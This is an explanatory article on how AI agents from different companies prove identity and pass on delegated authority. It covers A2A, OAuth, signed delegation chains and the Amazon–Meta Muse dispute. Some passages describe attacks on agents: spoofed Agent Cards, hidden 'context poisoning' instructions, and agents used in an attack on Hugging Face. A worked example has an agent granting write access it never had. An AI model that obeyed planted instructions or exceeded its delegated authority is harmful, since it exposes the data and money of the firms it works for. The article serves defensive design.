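# Connecting AI agents across organisations: identity, delegation, budgets, payment and handover at shutdown

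## What two organisations must settle before their agents can work together

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for someone and may call tools or other agents to do so. Many agents work entirely inside one company, but increasingly one firm's agent hands a job to an agent that another firm runs, and that agent may hand part of the job to a third. Agents from different makers can exchange requests and results over a common protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025. However, the receiving firm cannot tell from the messages alone whose agent is calling, what that agent may ask for, who will pay, or what happens to unfinished work if somebody switches the agent off. An administrator can answer these questions within one company, but two companies have no administrator in common, so they have to agree on the answers beforehand, in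 records that each side can check for itself.

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies. Alder, a manufacturer, wants a report on which of its suppliers might fail. It gives the job to Birch's agent, which may work on it between 09:00 and 15:00 and may spend up to $400. Birch's agent needs clean data before it can start the analysis, so it passes the data cleaning to Cedar's agent, with a deadline of 14:00 and a limit of $120. The $120 comes out of the $400, which leaves at most $280 for everything else. Alder and Cedar have never dealt with each other.

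### Roles, signatures and tokens

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for it. Alder is the principal for the supplier report, even though Birch runs the agent that writes it. The relying party is the organisation or service that receives an agent's request and must decide whether to honour it. Birch is the relying party when the request comes from Alder, and Cedar is when it comes from Birch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint review of 89 sources, uses "principal" more broadly, for every layer from the human user down to the tool that performs the last step. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding who has to answer for a bill.

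The same review separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. People often treat the two checks as one, but Cedar can be certain that Birch's agent sent a request without knowing whether Birch may send it Alder's supplier data.

Machines authenticate one another largely by digital signature. A company generates a pair of matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out. Software combines the private key with a document to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can then check, without contacting the signer, that the holder of the private key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't show who the signer is, so a relying party that verifies a signature with "Birch's key" still needs grounds for thinking the key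 is Birch's. Every such check therefore depends on a trust anchor, a public key or authority that the relying party has already decided to trust. A credential is signed data showing who an agent is or what it may do.

For ordinary requests, web services mostly rely on an access token, a short-lived credential that a program presents with each request. The usual way to get one is through OAuth, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In the usual arrangement, the program, or "client", first registers with an authorization server that the service trusts. It then asks for scopes, which are named permissions such as "read supplier files". Someone with the right to grant them approves, and the server issues a token that the service checks on each call, so nobody has to hand over a password. The token is commonly a bearer token, which anyone who gets a copy can use.

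### Where one company's arrangements stop working

Most of this is routine inside Birch, which has one login system, one set of access rules, one log, and an administrator who can disable any account. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that such arrangements do not carry over when the caller belongs to another organisation. The paper is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF. The IETF working group named in its header has not adopted it.

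The two organisations must first agree on a login system. Birch cannot look up Alder's agent in its own directory, so somebody has to add it. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from AGNTCY, an open-source project that promotes its own identity layer for agents, describes how this works under OAuth. For each agent and each partner, a person registers a client at the partner's authorization server, exchanges a secret and then looks after it. This is manageable for two firms, but twenty firms with five agents each, all calling one another, would need 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 registrations.

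Central access rules also work poorly between organisations. A company can have all its services consult one policy server before they act. But if Cedar had to consult Alder's server, every request would wait on the network, Cedar's work would stop whenever Alder's server did, and Alder would learn when and where anyone used its authority. Reece considers this last effect a loss of privacy, and Birch might not want a customer watching its subcontracting minute by minute.

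Each company's log also records only part of the work. Alder's log holds a request to Birch and, some hours later, a report. Cedar's holds a data file and an instruction from Birch. Suppose the report marks a healthy supplier as close to bankruptcy because of a data-cleaning error. Neither log alone is enough to explain the mistake, and either company could quietly edit its own before showing it to the others. Similarly, when an administrator disables an account at Alder, nothing changes at Cedar until Cedar learns of it and acts.

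Birch's agent works for many customers, so if it has permission to read supplier files, it might read the wrong customer's, by accident or because somebody tricked it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. Birch could avoid the problem by having its agent act with all of Alder's permissions, but then anyone who took over the agent would have those permissions too.

Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a firm check, on its own premises, a chain of delegations that began in another firm and narrows at each step, while also supporting withdrawal and a joint audit. Reece maintains an implementation and has a patent application in the field, and AGNTCY promotes its own identity layer, so both gain if readers accept that this gap exists. Surapani and colleagues, who sell nothing of the kind, reach a similar conclusion. They want every consequential action to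 be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards, and they judge that few documented deployments do all of this reliably from end to end.

### What A2A supplies

A2A is the most developed shared protocol so far. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the freeze of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, under Linux Foundation governance, to 17 August. AGNTCY notes a minor update, 1.0.1, in May. A2A is therefore a released specification with a governing body, which makes it a firmer basis than an Internet-Draft.

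The design assumes that neither agent can see how the other works. Alder sees a description of Birch's agent, a task number and a series of status reports, but not the model, the tools or the plan. It learns of Cedar only if Birch tells it. The two agents exchange everything through four kinds of object.

The Agent Card is a file, normally at a fixed address on the company's web domain, that describes an agent: its name, its skills, where to reach it and what kinds of login it accepts. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference to the version 1 data model, marks the name, description, version and skills, among other fields, as compulsory. It does not mark the fields for signatures or for the company that provides the agent as compulsory, so a valid card can omit who runs the agent. If a card does name Birch as the provider, somebody still has to check that claim.

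A message is one turn of communication, made up of text, file contents, links or structured data. A task is a unit of work with a state and an identifier, which is created by the agent that takes on the work. An artifact is what a task produces. In the example, Alder sends Birch a message and gets back the identifier of a new task. Birch's agent then sends a message to Cedar's agent, which opens another task with its own identifier. The cleaned dataset is an artifact of Cedar's task, and the finished report is an artifact of Birch's.

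Neither a message nor a task has a field for a price or a deadline, so Alder's "$400, by 15:00" has to be sent as plain text or in a free-form metadata field whose meaning the two firms have agreed on. A message can list other task numbers as background, but no field marks the cleaning task as part of the report task. AGNTCY points out that a request also does not name the skill it is meant to invoke, so the receiving agent has to work that out from the text.

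A task is in one of nine states:

| State | Meaning | Can the work go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The agent is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Yes, after a reply |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | No |
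| Failed | The task has ended with an error | No |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before it was complete | No |
| Rejected | The agent has declined the task, at the start or later on | No |
| Unspecified | Unknown; a technical placeholder | Not applicable |

AGNTCY describes the pause for authorisation as new in version 1.0, but the A2A Project's *Life of a Task* lists it under the lower-case state names the protocol used before then.

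The agent doing the work reports the task's state, so "completed" shows only that Birch considers its own report complete. The protocol has no state for Alder to accept or reject the report. A task that has ended takes no further messages, so Alder must open a new one to request a correction.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves a good deal more to whoever builds the agents. It requires a server to authenticate every request, but callers obtain their credentials outside the protocol, and the rules for what an authenticated caller may do are "implementation-specific". Signing an Agent Card is optional. Agents also don't have to detect duplicate messages, so a request that Alder resends after a network failure could start a second job and a second bill.

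Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, adds that a valid signature on a card protects only the card's integrity; whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work is a separate decision. The protocol also has no standard registry of agents and no shared meaning for skills, which are just names, tags and sample prompts. Payment is not part of the core protocol either. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists a payments protocol, AP2, among the new protocols that use A2A's extension mechanism. According to AGNTCY's comparison, version 1.0 also has no standard way to tie a credential to a particular task, and the current working draft leaves others to define how long an approval given mid-task lasts and how it can be withdrawn. AGNTCY wants to fill that gap itself, but its reading agrees with the specification's wording on authorisation.

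### Ten requirements for authority that crosses companies

Reece's draft lists what any solution ought to do but doesn't specify one, so it is a handy checklist for judging proposed mechanisms. This section keeps Reece's numbering and adds examples.

- R1, recursive attenuation. Each party may pass on authority no greater than what it received, and the next party must be able to verify this from the authority it is shown. Cedar should be able to see that $120 and 14:00 fit inside $400 and 15:00.
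- R2, cross-organisational verification. Cedar must be able to check authority that began at Alder even though the two firms have no agreement about this job.
- R3, no runtime callback. Cedar must be able to decide from what it has received and from its own stored copies of keys and revocation data, without contacting Alder at that moment.
- R4, proof of possession. Whoever presents a credential must show control of the key that goes with it, which makes a stolen copy useless. A plain bearer token fails here.
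- R5, principal binding. The chain must carry Alder's identity as principal all the way along, and Cedar must be able to verify that Birch's agent has not swapped in another customer.
- R6, dual-axis authorisation. An action may proceed only if the agent has authority for it and the principal has a right to the thing it touches. Birch's agent may read supplier files, and Alder has a right to its own files, so the agent may read those and no others.
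- R7, revocation with a known age. Cedar must be able to confirm offline that revocation data is genuine, and must be able to refuse a request when its copy is older than a set limit. That limit is the staleness bound.
- R8, tamper-evident audit. Each firm should keep its part of the record in a form that shows any later alteration, and the parts should fit together into one account.
- R9, format and transport agnosticism. All of this should work over the identity and messaging systems that firms already use.
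- R10, human approval at the moment of action. A principal must be able to mark certain kinds of action, such as a payment above a threshold, as needing a person's decision. Later agents in the chain may tighten that condition and may never drop it. The approval covers one exact action and works once, and a relying party that does not recognise the marking must refuse.

In the draft, R8 and R9 are worded as recommendations, while the other eight use the stronger "must". Some items conflict. For example, Reece concedes that R3 conflicts with quick revocation under R7, because a firm that never checks back learns late that an authority has been revoked. R2 is also limited, because software can fetch a stranger's public key, but somebody still has to make the original link between that key and a real company. Reece proposes that firms do this once, at first contact, and reuse the result.

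None of the ten items on the list stops an agent from misusing authority it properly holds, for instance after reading a web page with hidden instructions. The list also assumes that the agent has no access beyond its delegated authority. If Alder once gave Birch's agent a staff password and forgot about it, the agent can use that password to get data even when the delegation chain is flawless.

There is little evidence that anyone can meet the whole list. Reece reports an implementation that exercises all ten but gives no details. Two other projects have reported on R10 alone, and both fall short because neither yet carries the marking for human approval inside the delegated authority as it passes from agent to agent. The current revision dates from 31 August 2026 and lapses on 4 March 2027 unless Reece renews or replaces it.

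*Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (2026), which the IETF received on 30 July, declares a pending US patent application on authorising the actions of computational agents. The statement cites the list of requirements in section 5 of the draft's preceding revision. Reece offers all implementers a royalty-free licence for any claims they could not avoid infringing. A company planning to build to the requirements should still have a lawyer read the terms.

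### The records the three companies need

Reece's requirements cover authority and the evidence for it, but not setting money aside, accepting a delivery, paying for it or passing on unfinished work. A2A's task states and artifacts cover only a little of the rest. For the supplier report, Alder, Birch and Cedar need eight kinds of record between them. Each record needs a reader who can verify it, because a record that only its writer can verify is no help in a dispute.

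| Record | What it fixes in the example | Who writes it | Who must be able to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which company runs each agent, and which key belongs to it | Each company, for its own agent | Any company that receives a request or a result from that agent |
| Delegation | Alder to Birch: $400, 09:00 to 15:00. Birch to Cedar: $120, by 14:00 | Alder for its grant, Birch for the narrower one | Birch checks Alder's grant; Cedar checks both before starting; Alder checks both afterwards |
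| Revocation | Whether either grant has ended early | Whoever made the grant | Birch and Cedar, before they act, without a call to Alder |
| Budget | That $400 is set aside, and that $120 of it is for Cedar | Alder, or whoever holds its money, for the $400; Birch for the $120 | Birch and Cedar before they spend effort; Alder, to see that the total stays within $400 |
| Task and delivery | What each agent took on, what it delivered, and whether the receiver accepted it | The company doing the work, with the receiver adding its acceptance or refusal | Both sides of each delivery, and anyone who later judges a dispute |
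| Payment | Whether a particular payment went through | The company that receives the payment, or its payment provider | The payer, the payee, and anyone who later judges a dispute |
| Dispute terms | What counts as an acceptable report or dataset, who decides, and by when | Alder and Birch together; Birch and Cedar together; in both cases before work begins | Both signatories and whoever decides |
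| Handover | What is finished, what is open, and what the agent has promised or paid | The company whose agent is shutting down | The successor agent, and the company that gave out the task |

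## Proving which organisation stands behind an agent

A signed delegation or receipt is of little use to a reader who doesn't know whose key signed it, so identity comes before the other seven records. When Birch's agent calls Alder's file server at 09:00 to collect the supplier files, Alder must obtain the public key of the organisation that claims to be calling and establish that the key belongs to the Birch it hired.

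Software can check the signature on an agent's description without human help. Birch publishes its key at a web address and Alder's server fetches it, even if nobody at the two firms has ever met. But a fraudster could register the domain birch-analytics.example, publish a convincing description of an agent and sign it with a new key. Alder's server could fetch that key too, and the signature would match, so Alder might send its supplier files to the fraudster.

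A certificate that ties the key to Birch helps only if Alder knows whose key signed the certificate. A second certificate could cover that signer, and a third could cover the second's signer, but the series has to stop at a key that Alder accepts on other grounds, called its trust anchor. Alder might accept that key because a purchasing manager phoned Birch and compared the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from it, or because a body that Alder trusts looked Birch up in the companies register. No protocol removes the need for this vouching, and a good design can only change who does it, how often, and how many firms can rely on the result.

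In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) let each organisation choose its own trust anchors. They warn that universal identity schemes face practical problems over who governs the names and who distributes the anchors. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, and its March version expired on 16 September.

### Checking Birch's agent, step by step

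Alder's server begins by fetching the agent's card from Birch's web domain. If the address is in the contract, somebody at Alder has already connected it with Birch, but if the caller supplied it, Alder has no evidence yet that it belongs to Birch. The secure web connection shows that the answering server controls the domain name, though an ordinary web certificate does not show which company registered it.

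A false card can do harm before any work starts. Ghumare reports two attacks that the security firm Palo Alto Networks described. In "shadowing", a card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where requests go. In "context poisoning", the card's descriptions and sample prompts contain hidden instructions for the language model that reads them. *Card Signing*, the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, adds that a substituted card could drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

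Alder next checks the card's signature, following an exact procedure set by A2A version 1.0. A card is a text file, and two files with the same content can differ in spacing or field order, which would break a signature. The signer therefore first puts the card into a canonical form by leaving out the signature block and any fields that hold default values, sorting the remaining fields and removing spare whitespace. It then signs the result as a JSON Web Signature, an IETF standard. The signature's header names the key and can give an address from which to fetch it. Alder puts the card it received into the same canonical form, obtains the key and checks that the signature matches. Both sides must follow the rules exactly, because software that fails to remove the default fields will reject a genuine card.

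The card itself supplies the key's address, which is a weak point. A fraudster who replaces the card can sign the new one with his own key and give the address of his own key file, and the check will pass. Alder should therefore accept keys only from addresses it has already linked to Birch. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, likewise tells operators to decide which issuers they accept, how they obtain keys, which algorithms they allow and what happens when someone revokes a key.

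A2A makes signing optional, so an attacker could delete the signature from a card. Alder should therefore refuse an unsigned card from any partner that normally signs. In AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verifying separately, so a firm can sign every card it publishes while its partners never check the signatures.

Once the card has passed, Alder looks up the agent's identifier. In AGNTCY's design, the identifier comes from the agent's registration in a login system that Birch already runs, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, though a company may also issue its own identifiers. Each identifier leads to one file, called ResolverMetadata, which lists the agent's public keys, the purposes each key may sign for and the addresses of the agent's services. King and colleagues want an identifier to stay the same when the keys change, so that Alder's records about an agent still apply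 after a routine key replacement. They also want it to support a link to an accountable operator.

Alder then checks who vouches for all this. AGNTCY's Agent Badge is a Verifiable Credential, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard format for signed claims by an issuer about a subject. For an A2A agent, the badge contains the whole Agent Card. In AGNTCY's published example, the issuer has the same name as the fictional company, so the badge shows only that the company claims the agent as its own. As with a signed card, trusting the issuer is a separate decision, which AGNTCY acknowledges. AGNTCY also describes the Identity Node, the server that publishes badges, as a trust anchor, but it becomes one for Alder only if Alder decides to trust it.

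Everything Alder has checked so far is public, so anyone can download Birch's card, badge and key file and present them as their own. The last step is therefore the proof of possession that Reece's R4 requires. Alder sends a random number it has never used before, Birch's agent signs it, and Alder checks the signature against the key it has just accepted. A recording of an earlier answer fails because the number is different. The signed text should also include Alder's address, because otherwise a dishonest third server could forward Alder's number to Birch's agent and pass the answer back as its own.

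King and colleagues require proof of possession from agents. Besides signed challenges, they accept DPoP, an IETF standard that ties an OAuth access token to a key. With each request, the agent signs a short statement giving the address, the method and the time. Signing requires the private key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the next statement. If a thief copied the private key, Alder would see nothing wrong until Birch withdrew it. King and colleagues therefore recommend credentials that last hours or days and, where possible, hardware that never releases the key.

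### Four ways to identify a partner

Registering partners by hand took 1,900 registrations for twenty firms with five agents each, but it lets the person who sets up the account vouch for the partner at the same time.

Automating the registration only partly helps. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 5 February 2027, compares several methods. Dynamic Client Registration, an older IETF mechanism, lets an agent register itself, but the agent must do so separately with every partner, and the registration doesn't prove what its home organisation authorised. SCIM, a standard for copying account records between systems, can be slow for an agent that exists for a single task. Microsoft's Azure, for example, synchronises the records only every 20 to 40 minutes.

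Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) remove the need for registration. A program gives a web address as its client identifier, and the authorization server fetches the program's details from that address when it needs them (Smith, 2026, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*). The address also holds the public keys, so the two firms share no secret. The OAuth working group adopted the proposal in October 2025 (IETF, 2025, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, document history), and one version is dated November 2026 (IETF, 2026). The proposal is a working-group draft, which is further along than an individual draft but not yet a standard. AGNTCY reports that the July 2026 authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to reach tools, already recommend CIMD where no earlier registration exists.

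With CIMD, the twenty firms would publish 100 files, one for each agent. But each firm would still have to judge whether nineteen domain names belong to the companies it has in mind, a total of 380 judgements. CIMD links an agent to a domain very well, but Alder must rely on what it already knows to decide whether the domain is Birch's. If Birch forgets to renew the domain, or someone breaks into its web server, whoever takes control can replace the keys and impersonate Birch's agent. Diaconu and colleagues add that the whole file is public and that the method has no mechanism for expiry or revocation.

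OpenID Federation, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, lets a group of organisations rely on a common trust anchor, such as a trade association, to vouch for them. Birch publishes a signed statement on its own domain containing its keys and the name of the body that vouches for it. The association publishes its own signed statement, which also contains Birch's keys. Alder's server fetches both statements, follows the links up through any intermediate bodies to an anchor it trusts, then verifies every signature in the chain. Twenty firms would need only twenty enrolments, after which each could sign for its own agents.

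The drawback is that members depend on the association. If it admits a fraudster, every member lets him in, and it doesn't help two firms that have no trust anchor in common. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine points out that employees have long used agreed protocols to log in to a partner's systems, and that nothing comparable is in general use for agents. The lack of somebody to run the federation therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

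Verifiable credentials put the vouching in a signed document that the agent can carry. Diaconu and colleagues propose adding one to the CIMD file. In their basic flow, the server checks the credential with keys from the same file. If those keys are Birch's own, the credential adds no independent assurance, because whoever controls the file can also write the credential. It becomes useful for the second job when someone else signs it with a key that Alder already trusts. The draft and AGNTCY's post are not really independent endorsements of credentials, because several of the draft's authors work for Cisco and Skyfire, and AGNTCY lists Skyfire and Cisco's Duo among its partners.

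The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) is designed for this second job. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI, a 20-character code for a company, which issuers check against public registers. A vLEI is the signed, machine-readable version. GLEIF approves the organisations that issue it, and they check a company before they sign. Alder could trace a chain of signatures from GLEIF's key to Birch the registered company, whereas CIMD would identify only Birch's web domain. Birch would still have to sign a statement linking its company credential to the agent's key. There is little sign yet that agents use vLEIs in this way.

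| Method | Set-up for 20 firms with 5 agents each | Who vouches for the company | Reach | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration by hand | 1,900 registrations | The employee who sets up the partner | Partners already registered | A shared secret leaks, or nobody deletes it |
| CIMD | 100 web files and 380 judgements about domains | Each firm judges for itself | Any authorization server that supports the draft | Someone takes over the domain or the web server |
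| OpenID Federation | 20 enrolments; firms then sign for their own 100 agents | The federation's operator | Firms with an anchor in common | The operator admits an impostor or loses its key |
| Verifiable credentials from an outside issuer, such as vLEI | 20 company credentials; firms then sign for their own 100 agents | The issuer | Firms that accept the issuer | The issuer checks carelessly |

Alder and Birch have a contract, so they can write Birch's domain and key fingerprint into it and use CIMD from then on. Cedar has never dealt with Alder. It could take Alder's key from Birch, but Birch earns money if Cedar believes a solvent manufacturer stands behind the job, so Birch's word is weak evidence. Cedar would do better with an issuer that has no stake in the order. If there isn't one, someone at Cedar should find Alder's telephone number independently and call it.

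Current practice is well behind all four methods. Diaconu and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement study, which found that a large fraction of remote MCP servers expose their tools without authentication.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If every check succeeds, Alder knows that the caller controls a key which a trusted issuer ties to Birch. It doesn't know whether the agent is good at analysing suppliers. Birch wrote the list of skills on the card, and the signature protects that list from alteration whether or not it is accurate. The signature also doesn't cover the model behind the agent, which Birch can replace without changing the card.

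Authority for this task needs separate proof, since the same agent may call Alder on behalf of a different customer an hour later. Proof of identity also doesn't show that a company is honest. A dishonest company can have a registered name, a genuine credential and a well-protected key, and if it hides instructions in its own card, they will carry a valid signature. Alder's software should therefore treat the text of even a verified card as untrusted input and keep it away from any model that can act on it.

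An honest company's agent can do damage too. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that William Zhang, a digital specialist at the World Bank, compared the problem to a party for teenagers, where the host checks who comes in but still has to watch what they do inside. Zhang pointed to July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part during an internal evaluation. Verifying that OpenAI ran the agents would not have made them any safer, though it might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whom to call.

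### Amazon's block on Meta's shopping agent

A dispute between Amazon and Meta this autumn shows what happens when two companies have no shared way to identify an agent. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its user. According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, Muse uses a service's public programming interface where there is one, and otherwise operates the website through a browser with login details the user has supplied. A shop accessed through a browser in this way can mistake the agent for the customer.

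Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant. According to The Paypers, Amazon says that Meta never gave notice that Muse would visit the store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon objects to an undisclosed third party moving through customers' accounts, where it can see their order history. It compares Muse with food-delivery apps, which normally have the restaurants' agreement.

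Meta denies seeing the credentials. It says login data goes straight into encrypted storage that the agent cannot read, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse* (2026). This addresses the complaint about passwords, but it doesn't help Amazon tell which of its visitors are Muse.

SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their web requests, which Muse did not do. Infosecurity Magazine likens the rule to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. Any program could copy the snippet and pass for Muse. If Muse instead signed each request with a key published on Meta's domain, Amazon could tell the real agent from an imitation and choose to admit, limit or refuse it. Amazon currently recognises Muse by its traffic patterns, which is expensive and error-prone,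 according to the Infosecurity Magazine article. The article adds that if every shop writes its own rule, every developer has to build a separate handshake for each shop.

The courts have not filled the gap. Amazon won a preliminary injunction over Perplexity's shopping agent in March 2026 but lost it on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that under the federal anti-hacking law the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The Paypers notes that the ruling left open claims under a site's terms of service. Amazon relies on its terms against Muse.

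Missing identification explains only part of the dispute. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on 25 November that the companies were in talks and that the main issues were search results and advertising. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, much of which an agent could bypass. Both companies declined to comment to Herrera, whose account of the talks rests on unnamed sources. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said publicly that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Amazon might therefore still turn Muse away even if Muse proved its identity. Proof of identity would let Amazon apply its policy to the right agent, whatever that policy is. Shopify, by contrast, has confirmed that Muse can complete purchases through its platform.

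### What NIST, the ITU and the World Bank are doing

Three public bodies have taken up agent identity, but none has produced a standard yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026, with comments due by 2 April. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a possible demonstration project that would apply existing standards, such as OAuth, and produce a practical guide. The project would focus on companies that can see and control the agents in their own systems. It would help Birch manage its own agents, but it wouldn't help Cedar much when an unknown agent contacts it.

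The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents on 9 July 2026. The World Bank is working with it, mainly on government services. At a webinar on 11 November, the Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems support the checks a service must make before it lets an agent act. She rated them strong on authenticating the person who approves an action, partial on establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak on proving that someone may represent a company. She rated checking that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built". Her ratings concern public services, but the weak area is close to Alder's problem with Birch, since a company can only vouch for an agent through someone entitled to speak for the company.

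The Bank advises governments not to wait for standards. It recommends giving agents their own short-lived credentials, never a citizen's login, and keeping a register of trusted agents. The ITU group set its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, with others in Geneva in January 2027 and Dubai in May. The group cannot issue standards itself, but hands its reports to the ITU's security study group or to other standards bodies, which run their own approval procedures. So a formal ITU standard from this work looks unlikely before the second half of 2027.

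## Recording delegated authority through several agents

Suppose every identity check has succeeded. Cedar knows that Birch's agent wants it to clean a table of Alder's supplier payments, and it has Alder's public key from a source other than Birch. It still doesn't know whether Alder hired Birch, whether Birch may show the table to anyone else, or whether $120 is within what Alder agreed to spend. Cedar can answer all three questions from a delegation chain, the ordered record of who passed authority to whom, if each link is a signed record that it can check without Birch's help.

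### The fields of a delegation record

No adopted standard fixes the contents of such a record. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a single-author preprint about chains of agents in US government work, comes close to a general definition. Each of its tokens has an identifier, a source, a destination, a set of permitted actions, a statement of purpose, a set of policy rules, a hash of the preceding token, an expiry time and a signature. A hash is a short code that software computes from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. The supplier report also needs a named principal, a list of resources, a spending limit and a rule about further delegation.

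| Field | Alder's record for Birch | Birch's record for Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Alder | Birch's agent |
| Recipient | Birch's agent, with its public key | Cedar's agent, with its public key |
| Principal | Alder | Alder |
| Permitted actions | Read | Read |
| Resources | All of Alder's supplier records | The supplier payment table |
| Limits | $400; 09:00 to 15:00 | $120; until 14:00 |
| Right to delegate further | One more step | None |
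| Hash of parent record | None, as this is the first record | Hash of Alder's record |
| Signature | Alder's | Birch's agent's |

The key that Alder names as the recipient's must also sign Birch's record, which links the two records. The hash ties Birch's record to one particular grant from Alder. Without the hash, Cedar could keep using Birch's record after Alder had withdrawn that grant, by presenting it with another grant that Alder had given Birch.

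Attenuation, the rule that each step may narrow authority but never widen it, becomes a subset test. Write S₁ for the set of all requests that Alder's record permits and S₂ for the set that Birch's record permits. The chain is sound only if S₂ ⊆ S₁, and a longer chain only if Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ at every step. In practice, software compares the records field by field:

- Actions: {read} ⊆ {read}.
- Resources: the payment table is one of the supplier records.
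- Time: a period ending at 14:00 lies inside 09:00 to 15:00.
- Money: 120 ≤ 400. This compares two ceilings and doesn't add up what Birch gives to several subcontractors.
- Further steps: 0 ≤ 1 − 1.

The test has to compare each record with the one before it. Suppose Alder lets Birch read and write, Birch lets Cedar only read, and Cedar lets a fourth agent read and write. Cedar has passed on write access it never had, but comparing only the last record with the first would miss this, because the fourth agent has no more authority than Alder gave Birch.

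Separate lists of actions and resources can also hide a breach. If Alder let Birch read the supplier records and write to a reports folder, the two lists would be {read, write} and {supplier records, reports folder}. A record that let Cedar write to the supplier records would pass both comparisons, although Alder never allowed it. A record that grants more than one kind of permission should therefore pair each action with its resource.

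Plain lists and numbers are much easier to compare than elaborate policies. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allow a record to contain a policy written as a small program, but they concede that testing whether one program permits less than another may be computationally intractable. The receiving side may then rely on the sending server's assertion that the policy is narrower, which defeats much of the purpose of sending the policy.

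### Checking the chain from Alder to Cedar

Cedar receives both records with Birch's request. It can check them in this order, using keys it already has:

1. Verify the signature on the first record with Alder's key.
2. Confirm that the first record comes from the company that owns the data. Alder is both the issuer and the principal, and the records are Alder's own.
3. Verify the signature on the second record with the key that Alder named as recipient.
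4. Compute the hash of the first record and compare it with the one in the second.
5. Run the subset test, and confirm that the principal is still Alder.
6. Confirm that the second record names Cedar's own key, that the time is before 14:00, and that Cedar's stored revocation data lists neither record.

If all of this holds, Cedar has Alder's signed statement that Birch may read the supplier records and involve one more party. Cedar didn't have to contact Alder, which satisfies Reece's requirement that a relying party be able to decide without contacting the principal.

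Alder's file server becomes the relying party when Cedar's agent requests the payment table. It runs the same checks on the same two records, and also asks Cedar's agent to prove that it holds the key in the second record.

Cedar needs to check that $120 fits inside $400, so the procedure has the awkward commercial side effect of showing Cedar how much Alder is paying Birch. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines profiles with full, partial and actor-only disclosure of the path, among others. But if the $400 is hidden, Cedar can't check the limit itself and has to trust somebody else to have done so.

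### A grant that Birch has no right to make

Birch's agent now decides that Cedar would work faster by correcting mistakes directly in Alder's records, so it signs a second record that permits {read, write} on the payment table and leaves everything else unchanged.

Alder's and Birch's signatures are still valid, the hash matches, and the money and times are within the limits. But the action check fails because {read, write} is not a subset of {read}. Cedar should refuse the record and ask for a correct one. If Cedar skips this check and tries to write, Alder's file server detects the same fault and refuses the request.

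Birch can't repair the chain on its own. If it adds "write" to its copy of Alder's record, Alder's signature no longer matches. If it leaves that record out, the chain starts with Birch, and the server has no evidence that Birch may grant access to Alder's files. The faulty record also has Birch's signature on it, so Alder can later show that Birch's key was used to try to grant the extra permission.

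A server could instead allow only what every record permits, the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂, and let Cedar continue reading. This is equally safe for the data. But outright refusal alerts somebody to the faulty record before Cedar does two hours of work it can't deliver in the agreed form.

### When an authorization server issues each token

In the OAuth family of mechanisms, a server controls each step. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (IETF, RFC 8693, 2020), an adopted standard, lets a program send the server a token it already has and ask for a different one. For instance, a service that has received a customer's token can trade it for one suited to a call it must make to a back-end system. The program can also ask for fewer permissions than the old token granted.

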